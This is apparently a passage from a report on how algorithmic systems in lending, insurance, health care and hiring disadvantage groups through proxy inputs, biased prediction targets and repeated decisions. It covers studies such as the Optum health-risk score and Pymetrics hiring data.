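| Group's share of the population | Evidence that a 95% cut-off demands | Cut-off if the evidence is fixed at 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 614 | 37% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |

This removes the bias against small groups, but someone still has to choose B. With B set to 3, Sharma flagged education in Californian census data as a proxy for the category "some other race", which made up about 12% of people overall and at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma. With B set to 19, the cut-off would have been about 72%, and education would have passed easily. Sharma suggests using inputs that the industry already accepts, such as credit scores, as reference points, which could build existing practice into the standard. Sharma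 works for Upstart, an AI-based lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

Lenders would usually have to run the test on estimated race, which makes the result less accurate. If the estimate gives every member a 90% probability of belonging to the group and every non-member 10%, a region where the true share is 95% appears to have 86%. Sharma lowers the cut-off to compensate. If the estimate itself relies on people's addresses, this correction fails for ZIP codes, so the test is least dependable for ZIP codes, the most notorious proxy, in that case.

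Because the test takes one input at a time, it would also miss the single men who borrow for cars. To catch combinations of inputs, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia et al., 2025) trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the other inputs, then measures how often that model scores a random member of the group higher than a random non-member. Guessing would achieve 50%. The result was 99.8% for sex from chest X-rays and 93% for sex from census records used to predict income, but only 68% for race from census records used to predict employment. These figures measure how well a system could infer group membership, not whether it uses that information.

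For that, an auditor has to examine the system's outputs. In insurance, one way is the coefficient-shift test, which compares two formulas for the price:

price = a + φW + accepted risk factors

price = a′ + φ′W + κA + accepted risk factors

Here W is the suspect input and A is group membership. If W was partly standing in for A, its weight changes when A is added to the formula, so the test measures the difference, φ − φ′. For default rates in the supermarket example, W has a weight of 12 percentage points when the formula omits A and zero when it includes A.

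Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, ran the test on quotes from 34 car insurers across 923 Illinois ZIP codes, all for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents. The suspect input was each area's average claims cost, and A marked ZIP codes where most residents were not white. With the usual formula for statistical uncertainty, no insurer showed a significant shift. But that formula is meant for weights estimated from separate samples. Here both weights come from the same quotes and tend to rise and fall together, so the difference between them is much less uncertain. After Huang and Hooker corrected for this, the uncertainty fell by 92% on average and all 34 shifts became significant.

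They flagged the 16 insurers whose weights had shifted by more than 10%. Every insurer passed the bar for significance, so the 10% threshold alone determined which ones were flagged, and Huang and Hooker describe that threshold as a judgment. The largest shift was 22%, so even that weight kept most of its size after race was added to the formula. Claims costs therefore seem to have their own connection to price while also partly standing in for race. The data describe areas rather than individual drivers, and the formulas included few of the factors that insurers use, so the results can't establish how any one company treats its customers.

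### When the recorded outcomes are biased

An input proxy does more damage if the records used for training already disadvantage the group. Ceccon and colleagues tested this by tampering with standard research data sets. They took members of the disadvantaged group with a favorable recorded outcome, such as a high income, and changed some of those outcomes to unfavorable. (For the X-rays, "favorable" means a recorded illness, since that leads to treatment.) They trained models on the altered records without the protected attribute and tested them on unaltered ones. The gap in this table is the difference between the two groups in the share of favorable cases that the model recognized, in percentage points:

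| Protected attribute and prediction | How well the other inputs reveal the attribute | Gap with original records | Gap with 20% altered | Gap with all altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, illness on chest X-rays | 99.8% | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| Sex, income | 93% | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Race, reoffending | 69% | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Race, employment | 68% | 5 | 5 | 9 |

When the other inputs clearly revealed group membership, the models learned to predict bad outcomes for that group in particular. With weaker proxies, the models could not distinguish the group whose outcomes had been altered. In the employment data, for instance, they predicted worse outcomes for both groups, and the gap grew much less. Weak proxies therefore spread the harm from biased records more evenly without removing it.

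The same pattern helps explain when deleting inputs works. As the researchers deleted the most revealing inputs one by one, altered records had less effect on the gap. This effect shrank more in the income data, where there was more to delete. In a separate test on unaltered records, deleting only the most revealing input greatly reduced the disadvantage of unmarried people in the income data but barely changed the racial gap in the employment data.

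The experiments also give only limited support to the idea that a group suffers mainly because it is rare in the training data. Leaving the disadvantaged group out of training clearly widened the gap in only two of eight comparisons. When a fifth of the group's favorable outcomes were recorded incorrectly, leaving it out sometimes even narrowed the gap. Errors in real records are unlikely to be so neatly random, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to working systems. The role of input proxies should carry over better, since a model can treat a group differently only if its inputs contain some information about who belongs to it.

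### Dialect as a proxy in language models

A language model has no race column to delete, and people's writing can reveal their background. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues found that language models assigned systematically worse outcomes to speakers of African American English on the basis of dialect alone, as Sharma recounts. The problem has persisted even though developers have since replaced those models. Kondapally and colleagues reported in 2026 that this covert bias grows when a model compares texts in different dialects side by side. When an employer asks a model to rank written applications, the model has to make this kind of comparison, so testing it on one application at a time could understate the bias.

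General-purpose language models probably cannot be made blind to group membership. Anthis and colleagues argued in 2025 that they cannot, partly because a model can infer a person's group from what the person writes. Sharma suggests screening texts for signs of group membership and rewriting those that reveal it, for example in standard English. But researchers have not tested extensively whether such rewriting preserves the meaning, and in a job application the employer may also want to judge the writing itself.

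### Removing an input, adjusting it or finding another model

Removing an input also removes any predictive information it carries beyond group membership. Sharma trained a model on the Californian census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. It ranked a random high earner above a random low earner 89.6% of the time with education among its inputs and 88.7% without. The loss is small, but lenders care about small losses, and some inputs matter more to a model's predictions.

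A more troubling objection to deleting proxies is that it can hurt the group it should protect. Suppose that 100 minority applicants differ only in their rent records. Half have always paid on time and have a 10% risk of default, while the other half have a 30% risk. A lender that refuses anyone at 20% or above approves the first 50. If it deletes rent records because they correlate with race, it scores all 100 applicants at 20% and refuses everyone. If the risks were 5% and 25%, the average would be 15%, and the lender would approve all 100 after deletion. Whether the group gains or loses depends on whether its average risk is below the threshold. Lenders also argue that credit scores have expanded lending to minorities compared with other methods, a claim Kumar and colleagues consider credible.

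Deleting an input often changes very little. When the Federal Reserve Board dropped inputs from its model one at a time, the average score of most groups moved by a point or less, because the remaining inputs overlapped with the missing one. One input, the average age of accounts, was an exception.

One reply to the objection is to keep the input and adjust it. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) explains a method that the economists Pope and Sydnor proposed in 2011. The lender includes the protected attribute when fitting the model, so that the other inputs don't absorb its effect, and then gives everyone the same value for it when calculating scores. In the supermarket example, this reduces the supermarket's weight to zero, while an input with its own connection to repayment keeps the weight due to that connection. But the method corrects distortions in either direction, so it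 won't necessarily raise a disadvantaged group's scores. Holding age constant in the credit model, for example, lowered young people's scores.

A cruder adjustment is to cap the input. A lender could treat every credit history longer than, say, ten years as ten years, so that a very long history no longer reveals an applicant's age. Sharma generalizes this with a second model that shifts each person's value for the input by an amount calculated from their other inputs. At one setting, this cut the highest group share in the education example from 29% to 16% and kept about three quarters of the accuracy that education had added. Adding enough random noise to make the input reveal equally little about group membership removed nearly all of that gain. Sharma did not report whether the resulting decisions were more equal, and the other inputs combined could still reveal race.

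Pope and Sydnor's method and Sharma's method both need data on group membership during training. Many lenders avoid using such data because they fear that any use of race in building a model counts as unequal treatment. Black and colleagues found that lenders often keep the data from the people who build the models. One engineer described a process in which the builders learned that a model had failed its test for unequal impact and needed changing, but could not see the analysis.

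Another reply is that other models are usually almost as accurate as the best one, and some of them treat groups more equally. Most lenders in the interviews searched for these models by removing one input at a time and retraining. A few built thousands of candidate models with different designs and chose the fairest among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. The second method looks better, because removing single inputs explores only a few of the possible models and leaves combinations of proxies largely intact.

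Adopting the fairer model is a business decision for the lender, and many interviewees said their firms would accept almost no loss of performance. One recalled modelers arguing that "a .000001 change" in a measure of accuracy was meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they could not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity. The comparison is fair, although interviews with 35 people cannot show how common such double standards are.

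Accuracy here also means only accuracy at predicting the recorded outcome. If a hospital trains a system to predict what patients cost instead of how ill they are, removing an input that reveals race may make the system worse at predicting costs but better at identifying sick patients.

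## Prediction targets that carry past inequality

A hospital that predicts patients' costs to find the sickest is using cost as a target proxy, a recorded outcome that stands in for what one actually wants to know.

Target proxies are harder to deal with than input proxies. A developer can delete an input and retrain the system, but cannot train it without a target. Developers also measure accuracy against the target, so a flaw in it distorts both training and testing.

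### How better predictions can widen the gap

A patient's need, H, is the dollars of care the patient would receive with good access to doctors, and C is the cost in the records. If C = H for a well-served group, and members of an underserved group receive d dollars less care at the same level of need, then C = H − d for the underserved group.

A system that predicted costs perfectly would give every patient a score equal to their cost, C. Among patients with the same score r, those in the well-served group would have a need of r, and those in the underserved group would have a need of r + d.

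A less accurate system may do better. Let p(x) be the probability that someone with inputs x belongs to the underserved group. If the inputs also reveal the person's need, the best possible prediction of cost is

E[C | x] = H − p(x) × d.

Suppose that 20% of patients are underserved, that d is $2,000 and that the inputs contain no information about group membership. Then p(x) is 0.2 for everyone, and every patient with a need of $10,000 gets a score of $9,600. This score overestimates cost by $1,600 for the underserved patients and underestimates it by $400 for the rest, but equally ill patients get equal scores. If the developer adds inputs that reveal the group, the scores become $8,000 for the underserved patients and $10,000 for the rest, which match their costs exactly. A hospital that helps everyone who scores $9,000 or more would help all of these patients under the first system, but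 would turn away the underserved ones under the second.

More training data would not help, because it only brings the system closer to E[C | x], which already includes the gap. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that, for a broad class of models, more inputs can make predictions worse. Suppose that, among people who are alike in every other input, an extra input rises with the recorded outcome but is unrelated to the real outcome or falls with it. Adding that input improves predictions of the record and worsens predictions of reality. The common advice to use all available data is sound when records differ from reality only by random noise that affects everyone alike.

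### A health-risk score trained on costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a commercial score that US hospitals use to choose patients for care-management programs, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score roughly 200 million Americans a year. The study did not name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

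The researchers had the system's inputs, its scores and the patients' later records. Outsiders rarely get all three for a commercial system. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its program if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th.

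The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The target was the patient's total medical cost in the following year.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings confirmed that Black patients were sicker at equal scores, with higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anemia. The gap in long-term blood sugar alone was the size that other research associates with a 30% difference in mortality.

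The explanation is that hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency care and dialysis, which suggests that some got treatment late. Obermeyer and colleagues list several likely causes that they cannot separate with their data, including transport, work and child care commitments, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

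Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent any of this, because a patient's low spending last year is a good predictor of low spending next year, even if the system does not infer the patient's race.

### The tests that this score would pass

The score was almost perfectly calibrated on cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An evaluator who compared predicted with actual costs separately for each race would have found a difference of 3% or 4% and no sign that the score favored white patients.

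Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the bias either. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the scores and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, which implies a selection rate of about 4.5% for Black patients and 2.8% for white patients. Raw averages would also have hidden the spending gap. Black patients cost more on average, $8,442 against $7,540, because they were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2.

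This system would therefore have passed a disaggregated evaluation against the recorded target. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that it would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost is a reliable and well-measured record of how much care people use. Such checks are still part of normal practice. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* describes a model for patients on Medicaid, the US insurance program for people with low incomes, and tests its cost predictions for bias by comparing predicted and observed costs by race and ethnicity. This comparison can reveal that a model gets one group's costs wrong, but not that the group's costs are too low for its needs.

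### Training the system on something else

To find out how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only the target. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the patients whom each model placed above the 97th percentile:

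| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models look fairly similar by the usual measures, and a developer could have defended any of them. But the model trained on chronic conditions placed nearly twice as many Black patients in the top group as the one trained on total costs.

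The study's most widely quoted result is larger: a simulated correction raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers swapped white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swap relies on illnesses recorded in the year the score was meant to predict, which no system could know in advance. It also never promotes a sicker white patient from below the threshold. The 46.5% therefore better indicates how large the disparity was than what share a well-designed system would select, for which the 26.7% is a more realistic guide.

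A developer who has only cost records can still reduce the problem by choosing inputs carefully. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict costs from a synthetic version of the hospital data. One used all 150 available inputs, and the other used the 128 that remained after past costs and demographic details were removed. At every program size, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases and enrolled more Black patients.

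### Whether cost was the right target

UnitedHealth responded that the researchers had confirmed the model to be "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", the Star Tribune reported. That would be a complete defense for some purposes, such as setting a budget, where an insurer needs to know how much it will spend on its patients even if it should spend more on some of them.

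Care management has a different purpose, but saving money is part of it, so Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice. These programs save money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in the hospital, while they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A payer who cared only about savings should therefore want to find the patients with high avoidable costs. In the table, the model trained on avoidable costs did this better than the one trained on total costs (21.5% against 18.7%), and its top group had a larger share of Black patients. At this hospital, total cost was therefore a poor target even for a payer who only wanted to save money.

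Cost was an easy target to obtain, however. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explains that cost summarizes many health needs in one number, appears in many data sets and requires no cleaning.

Illness is not quite the right target either, because a very sick patient may gain little from a care manager. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator. The study compared two ways of ranking 9,266 high-risk Medicaid patients in Washington State. Some clinics kept contacting patients in order of their risk of emergency visits and hospital stays, while others switched to ranking them by how much care management was predicted to reduce such visits. The switch was associated with 92 fewer visits per 1,000 patients per month,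 and the effect was similar across racial and ethnic groups.

The researchers did not assign clinics at random, and some of the researchers work for Waymark, which provides the care and is paid out of the savings. Their measure of benefit counts only emergency visits and hospital stays. A patient who needs help but stays away from hospitals has no visits to prevent, so this target could reflect differences in access too.

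### Doctors' corrections

Optum also argued that the score was only one of many pieces of information and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The researchers could test this directly because the hospital data included which patients had enrolled.

Of those patients, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had drawn the same number of patients at random from each level of the score, 18.3% would have been Black. The doctors' judgment therefore changed the share by less than one percentage point, a difference that could easily be chance by the study's own test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have raised the share to 26.9%, so doctors could have corrected the score far more than they did. They were also not prompted to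 consider patients below the 55th percentile, however ill those patients were.

Other hospitals may use the tool better. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst quoted by Fierce Healthcare, pointed out that the study looked at a single medical center, and asked whether the problem was the tool or the way the hospital used it. Her criticism is fair for enrollment decisions, because nobody has shown that doctors elsewhere correct the score as little. But it does not apply to the score itself, because Optum found the same pattern when it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country. At equal scores, the Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients.

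### A cost model without the gap

Other products may have the same flaw. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Study* (2020) summarizes an investigation by the health news site STAT, which found similar problems in several algorithms at hospitals across the US. But a competitor, the actuarial firm Milliman, reported a different result for two cost-predicting models it sells. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, its employees Rode and Leida (2020) compared 135,247 Black patients on Medicare, the federal program mainly for people over 65, with the same number of white patients of similar ages. In the top 3% of scores from one model, white patients had 21.7 chronic conditions on average and Black patients 21.5. The other model showed no gap either.

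Rode and Leida suggest that their models avoid the bias because they don't use past costs as an input and make little use of procedure codes. This fits both the formula above and the experiment in which dropping past costs helped. But the spending gap among these Medicare patients was probably also small to begin with, so the models had little inequality to reproduce. One of the models predicted the average costs of both groups to within 0.2% and still showed no gap in illness, which would be very unlikely if Black patients in this sample cost much less than white patients with the same recorded illnesses.

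The results deserve some caution because the vendor tested its own product and because both the models and the test rely on diagnoses in insurance claims. The models calculate their scores from one year's diagnoses, and the test counts the next year's. Someone who rarely sees a doctor will have few diagnoses in either year and will therefore appear healthy in both the scores and the test, a limitation that Rode and Leida acknowledge.

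### Diagnoses also depend on access to care

The same doubt applies to the original study, which relied mainly on recorded chronic conditions. If Black patients are less likely to be diagnosed, their records understate how ill they are. But the study already found more recorded conditions among Black patients at equal scores, so undiagnosed illness would make the true gap larger than the measured one. In the Milliman test, the same error would hide a real gap.

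Laboratory results and blood pressure readings help because they do not depend on a doctor deciding to record a diagnosis. But someone still has to take the measurements, so people who never visit a clinic are still missing from the data.

A count of chronic conditions also gives mild hypertension and heart failure equal weight. Two groups with the same count may therefore differ in how ill they are, and a model trained to predict the count will reproduce that flaw along with any gap in diagnosis. The count is a better target than cost for this purpose, but it is still a proxy.

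### What the developer and regulators did

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues approached the developer, Optum. Together they changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and kept the inputs and training method the same. In the national data, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. The researchers continued to work with the company without pay, hoping to include such changes in a later version of the product. Optum thanked them but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, although the company's own analysis had produced the same result.

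On October 25, 2019, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, calling on the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. They stated that discriminatory results were unlawful in the state, even if unintended. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* recounts that in 2020 Congress asked a federal agency to review the use of race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in health care. That description fits formulas that adjust for race, such as one for estimating kidney function, better than it fits a score that leaves race out.

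*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) examined four common models that predict whether a patient will return to the hospital within 30 days. All four predict hospital use, which depends on insurance, local resources and willingness to seek care as well as on illness. None of the published validation studies had compared the models' performance for Black and white patients.

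The industry's basic approach seems to have changed little. According to Sheth and colleagues, Medicaid programs in 2026 still typically choose patients for care management using scores that predict future costs or hospital use.

### Arrests, ratings and current staff

In criminal justice, the goal is usually to predict whether someone will commit another crime, but the available records show whether the police arrest them again. This problem affects criminal risk scores such as COMPAS. The error is often in the opposite direction from the error with health costs. If the police patrol one area more heavily, its residents will have more arrests for the same behavior, so d in the formula is negative and the system overstates their risk.

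Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offenses, because each offense there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If past behavior is a guide to future behavior, that person is also less likely to offend again, even though they are more likely to be arrested again. A system trained to predict arrests will therefore give a higher score to the person with the lower risk of offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated this with records of 25,918 felony arrest cases. They simulated the actual offending because nobody records it, and whether location improved or worsened the predictions depended on their assumptions about crime in heavily policed areas.

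Employers face a similar problem in defining a "good worker". If supervisors rate women lower than men for the same work, a system trained on those ratings will learn to rate women lower too, provided its inputs reveal sex. Some employers instead use their current staff as the model of a good worker. This avoids biased ratings but reproduces past hiring decisions, because the people the firm wrongly rejected are missing from the examples. Wang and colleagues mention a résumé-screening system at Amazon that favored men after training on data from a period when most applicants were men. Amsterdam's welfare model used past investigations as its target, which raises a similar question about whom officials chose to investigate.

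### Checking a target

The first step in checking a prediction target is to write down the real aim without referring to any database. A developer who writes "find the patients who would benefit most from a care manager" can see that predicted cost is a substitute for benefit. Starting with "find the patients with the highest predicted cost" means assuming that the substitute is a good one.

The developer then needs a second measure of the aim, ideally one whose errors have a different source. For illness, this could be a blood test instead of a medical bill. For speeding, one study described by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used mobile phone movements to estimate how much people sped in different neighborhoods. It found that the number of tickets varied even where the amount of speeding was the same. The second measure may be too expensive to collect for everyone, but a sample too small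 for training is often large enough for a check.

With that measure, call it M, the evaluator compares people from different groups who have the same score. If the score treats the groups alike, then

E[M | score = r, group A] = E[M | score = r, group B]

at every score r. This is the calibration check from the first section of the report with one change: M takes the place of the recorded target. For the health-risk score, the two sides are nearly equal when M is cost. When M is the number of chronic conditions, they are 4.8 and 3.8 at the 97th percentile.

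If several targets are available, the developer can also train a model on each and compare who ends up in the top group, as in the table above. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs less data. It estimates how many examples a simple neural network would need to learn the patterns in each group's records. If the estimates for high-risk Black and high-risk white patients differ widely, the "high-risk" label may cover different kinds of patients in each group. With 1,024 patients, the estimates differed significantly when cost defined high risk, but not when chronic conditions did. Such a difference is a warning sign, but the method can't establish which target is closer to the real aim, because a target that missed the same illnesses in both groups would show no difference.

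Sometimes no second measure exists, as with crimes that nobody reports. The developer can then simulate the real outcome under a range of plausible assumptions and check whether the choice of inputs or target is still a good one. In the felony arrest data, leaving out location was better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, while including it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest records alone cannot show which is true, so a developer who includes location is relying on a belief about crime that measuring the system's accuracy does not test.

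## How disadvantage accumulates across decisions and over time

A hospital that ranks patients by predicted cost will tend to underestimate the needs of the same patients every year. Disadvantage builds up in this way whenever the same people repeatedly encounter the same system or similar ones. It can also build up through a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data that developers later use to train or evaluate it. For example, a lender that refuses a group of borrowers gets no repayment records from them, so it may never learn that it was wrong to refuse them.

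### One vendor and 156 employers

The best evidence on repeated decisions comes from hiring. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people sent to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the employers screened applicants with models from one vendor, Pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor supplied the data voluntarily and could not veto the results.

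An applicant for one of these jobs plays 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. For each client, Pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job from those of random people in its database. The model then gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5.

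The average position drew 2,404 applications, and the models recommended about 58% of applicants. Employers are unlikely to look at the rest, so the researchers treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, although they could not see whom the employers hired.

Pymetrics's models do not use anyone's name, race or résumé, and the company tries to remove group differences from each model before a client uses it. In its own earlier analysis, the company found no racial gap large enough to attract legal scrutiny.

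### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

That analysis used the impact ratio, a measure from US employment law that divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a model recommends 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, and no group has a higher rate than white applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 45 / 60, or 0.75. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, or "adverse impact", a threshold known as the four-fifths rule.

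A low ratio can also arise by chance, especially when few people apply, so the gap must be statistically significant as well. Let s be the group's selection rate and n its number of applicants, let s* and n* be the same figures for the most selected group, and let p be the selection rate of the two groups combined. The test calculates

z = (s* − s) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/n*) )

and the gap counts if z is at least 1.96. If the two groups really had the same chance, a difference this large in either direction would occur about 5% of the time. With 40 Black and 200 white applicants, the gap between 45% and 60% gives a z of 1.75 and does not count. With twice as many applicants from each group, the same gap gives a z of 2.48 and does.

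Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the main employment discrimination statute. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that statute, plans to rescind its part of the guidelines and projected in its agenda that this would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The ratio would still be a useful measurement without the guidelines.

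### What the pooled figures hid

When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, every racial group passed the four-fifths rule, as Pymetrics had found. They then tested each position separately, because the guidelines concern individual jobs. The last column shows how many more applications the models would have recommended if, in the positions with adverse impact, they had selected the group as often as the most selected group:

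| Group | Pooled selection rate | Ratio to the white rate | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | Missing recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.46% | 0.82% | 1,519 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.80% | 1.56% | 647 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.32% | 14.74% | 29,320 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.62% | 25.87% | 11,513 |

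After a correction for testing many positions at once, 82 of 772 positions had adverse impact against Black applicants. Without the correction, 17.6% did. These positions received a disproportionate share of Black applicants' applications, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (The researchers' summary for Stanford HAI, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives the share of Black applicants as 26%, but in the paper that figure refers to applications.) For both Black and Asian applicants, the missing recommendations amount to more than a quarter of the applications each group sent to the affected positions.

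Stanford HAI gives the example of a vendor whose models often recommend Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the gaps cancel out in the average. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that this was roughly what they found.

The figures partly support this. Adding the missing recommendations would raise the pooled rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, above the white rate, so the other positions must have partly made up for the affected ones. Their models may have recommended Black applicants slightly more often than white applicants, or Black applicants may have applied more often for jobs where most people pass. Large gaps in the opposite direction were rare, since only four positions had an adverse impact on white applicants.

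Even grouping the positions by type of occupation hid almost all of the adverse impact. The exception was architecture and engineering, where the impact ratio was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, but very few positions fell into this category.

The results look even worse for intersectional groups. Black women sent 44% of their applications to positions that adversely affected them as a group, and Black men sent 35%, compared with 26% for Black applicants as a whole. At least part of the increase comes from the measure itself, because each group is now compared with the most selected of eight groups instead of four, and the highest of eight rates is usually higher than the highest of four.

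### How far the racial gaps can be trusted

About 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, because they could not count affected applicants who left the question blank and had to skip positions where fewer than 30 people answered it. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the percentages are less certain, since people who report their race may differ from those who don't. The applicants are from around the world, and London is their most common city, so many of the positions may fall outside US law.

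In Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026), Dan Jurafsky, another of the researchers, says they don't yet know why the gaps arise. In the interview with Smith, Bana guesses that behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and people who have been poor may have good reasons to be more cautious. The target could also contribute, because the models are trained to find people who resemble a firm's current staff, and those staff may not be very diverse.

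The vendor, Pymetrics, apparently did try to remove bias. In a study it funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. But the people who apply for a particular job may differ from those in the training data, so a model that passes a test for adverse impact before release can fail it afterward.

Harver now owns Pymetrics, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*. Harver's *Summary of Bias Audit Results*, prepared for New York City's law on hiring algorithms, states that candidates from all groups have "nearly equal chances of advancing". Such a statement can be accurate for pooled results and still leave out the positions with large gaps between groups. An employer needs separate figures for each of its vacancies to know whether they have such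 gaps.

Human screening has biases too. In an experiment published in 2022, the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Bommasani and colleagues note that applicants with distinctively Black names faced discrimination at about 7% of positions. The 7% figure is not directly comparable with the 10.62% for Pymetrics, because the experiment measured the effect of a name on otherwise similar résumés, while the Pymetrics figure compares the results of real groups of people.

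### Rejection by every employer

Testing each position separately still doesn't show what happens to one person across several applications. Suppose two employers each recommend 60 of the same 100 applicants. If they decide independently, 36 people get two recommendations, 48 get one and 16 get none. If they use the same model, the same 60 people get two recommendations and the other 40 get none. Each employer's selection rate is the same in both cases, but two and a half times as many people get no recommendation under the shared model.

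Systemic rejection means being turned down for every position one applies to. In the Pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten got no recommendations. The figure for ten applications gets more attention, but it represents only about 20 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions. The figure for four applications represents about 3,600 of the 35,712 people who applied to four. Most applicants, 84%, applied only once.

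Some people will get only rejections by bad luck, so Bommasani and colleagues compare these rates with an independence baseline. If a person applies to k positions with selection rates s₁, s₂, … sₖ, and each employer decides independently, the chance of no recommendation is

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ).

If every position selected 58% of its applicants and decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would less than 0.02% of those who applied to ten. Selection rates actually vary, so the researchers calculated the baseline from the positions that people applied to. At every number of applications, the observed rate of systemic rejection, meaning rejection from every position, was significantly higher than this baseline.

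One reason is that people don't start afresh with each application. Pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days. Lichtenberg describes this as getting "the same score, twice", which is true only if both employers use the same model. The data include 42 models that more than one employer used, but very few people applied to two employers that used the same model. More often, different models weigh the same game results in similar ways.

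### The vendor's influence or lasting differences between applicants

The independence baseline treats applicants as interchangeable. If some people are less suited to most of the jobs they apply for, they will get repeated rejections even from employers that have nothing in common. Suppose that every employer decides separately, but that 10% of applicants have a 90% chance of rejection each time and the other 90% have a 37% chance. The average rejection rate is then 42%, as in the Pymetrics data. The share of people with no recommendation would be:

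| Number of applications | Independence baseline | Two kinds of applicant, separate decisions | Pymetrics data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2% | 8.2% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 3.5% | 4% |

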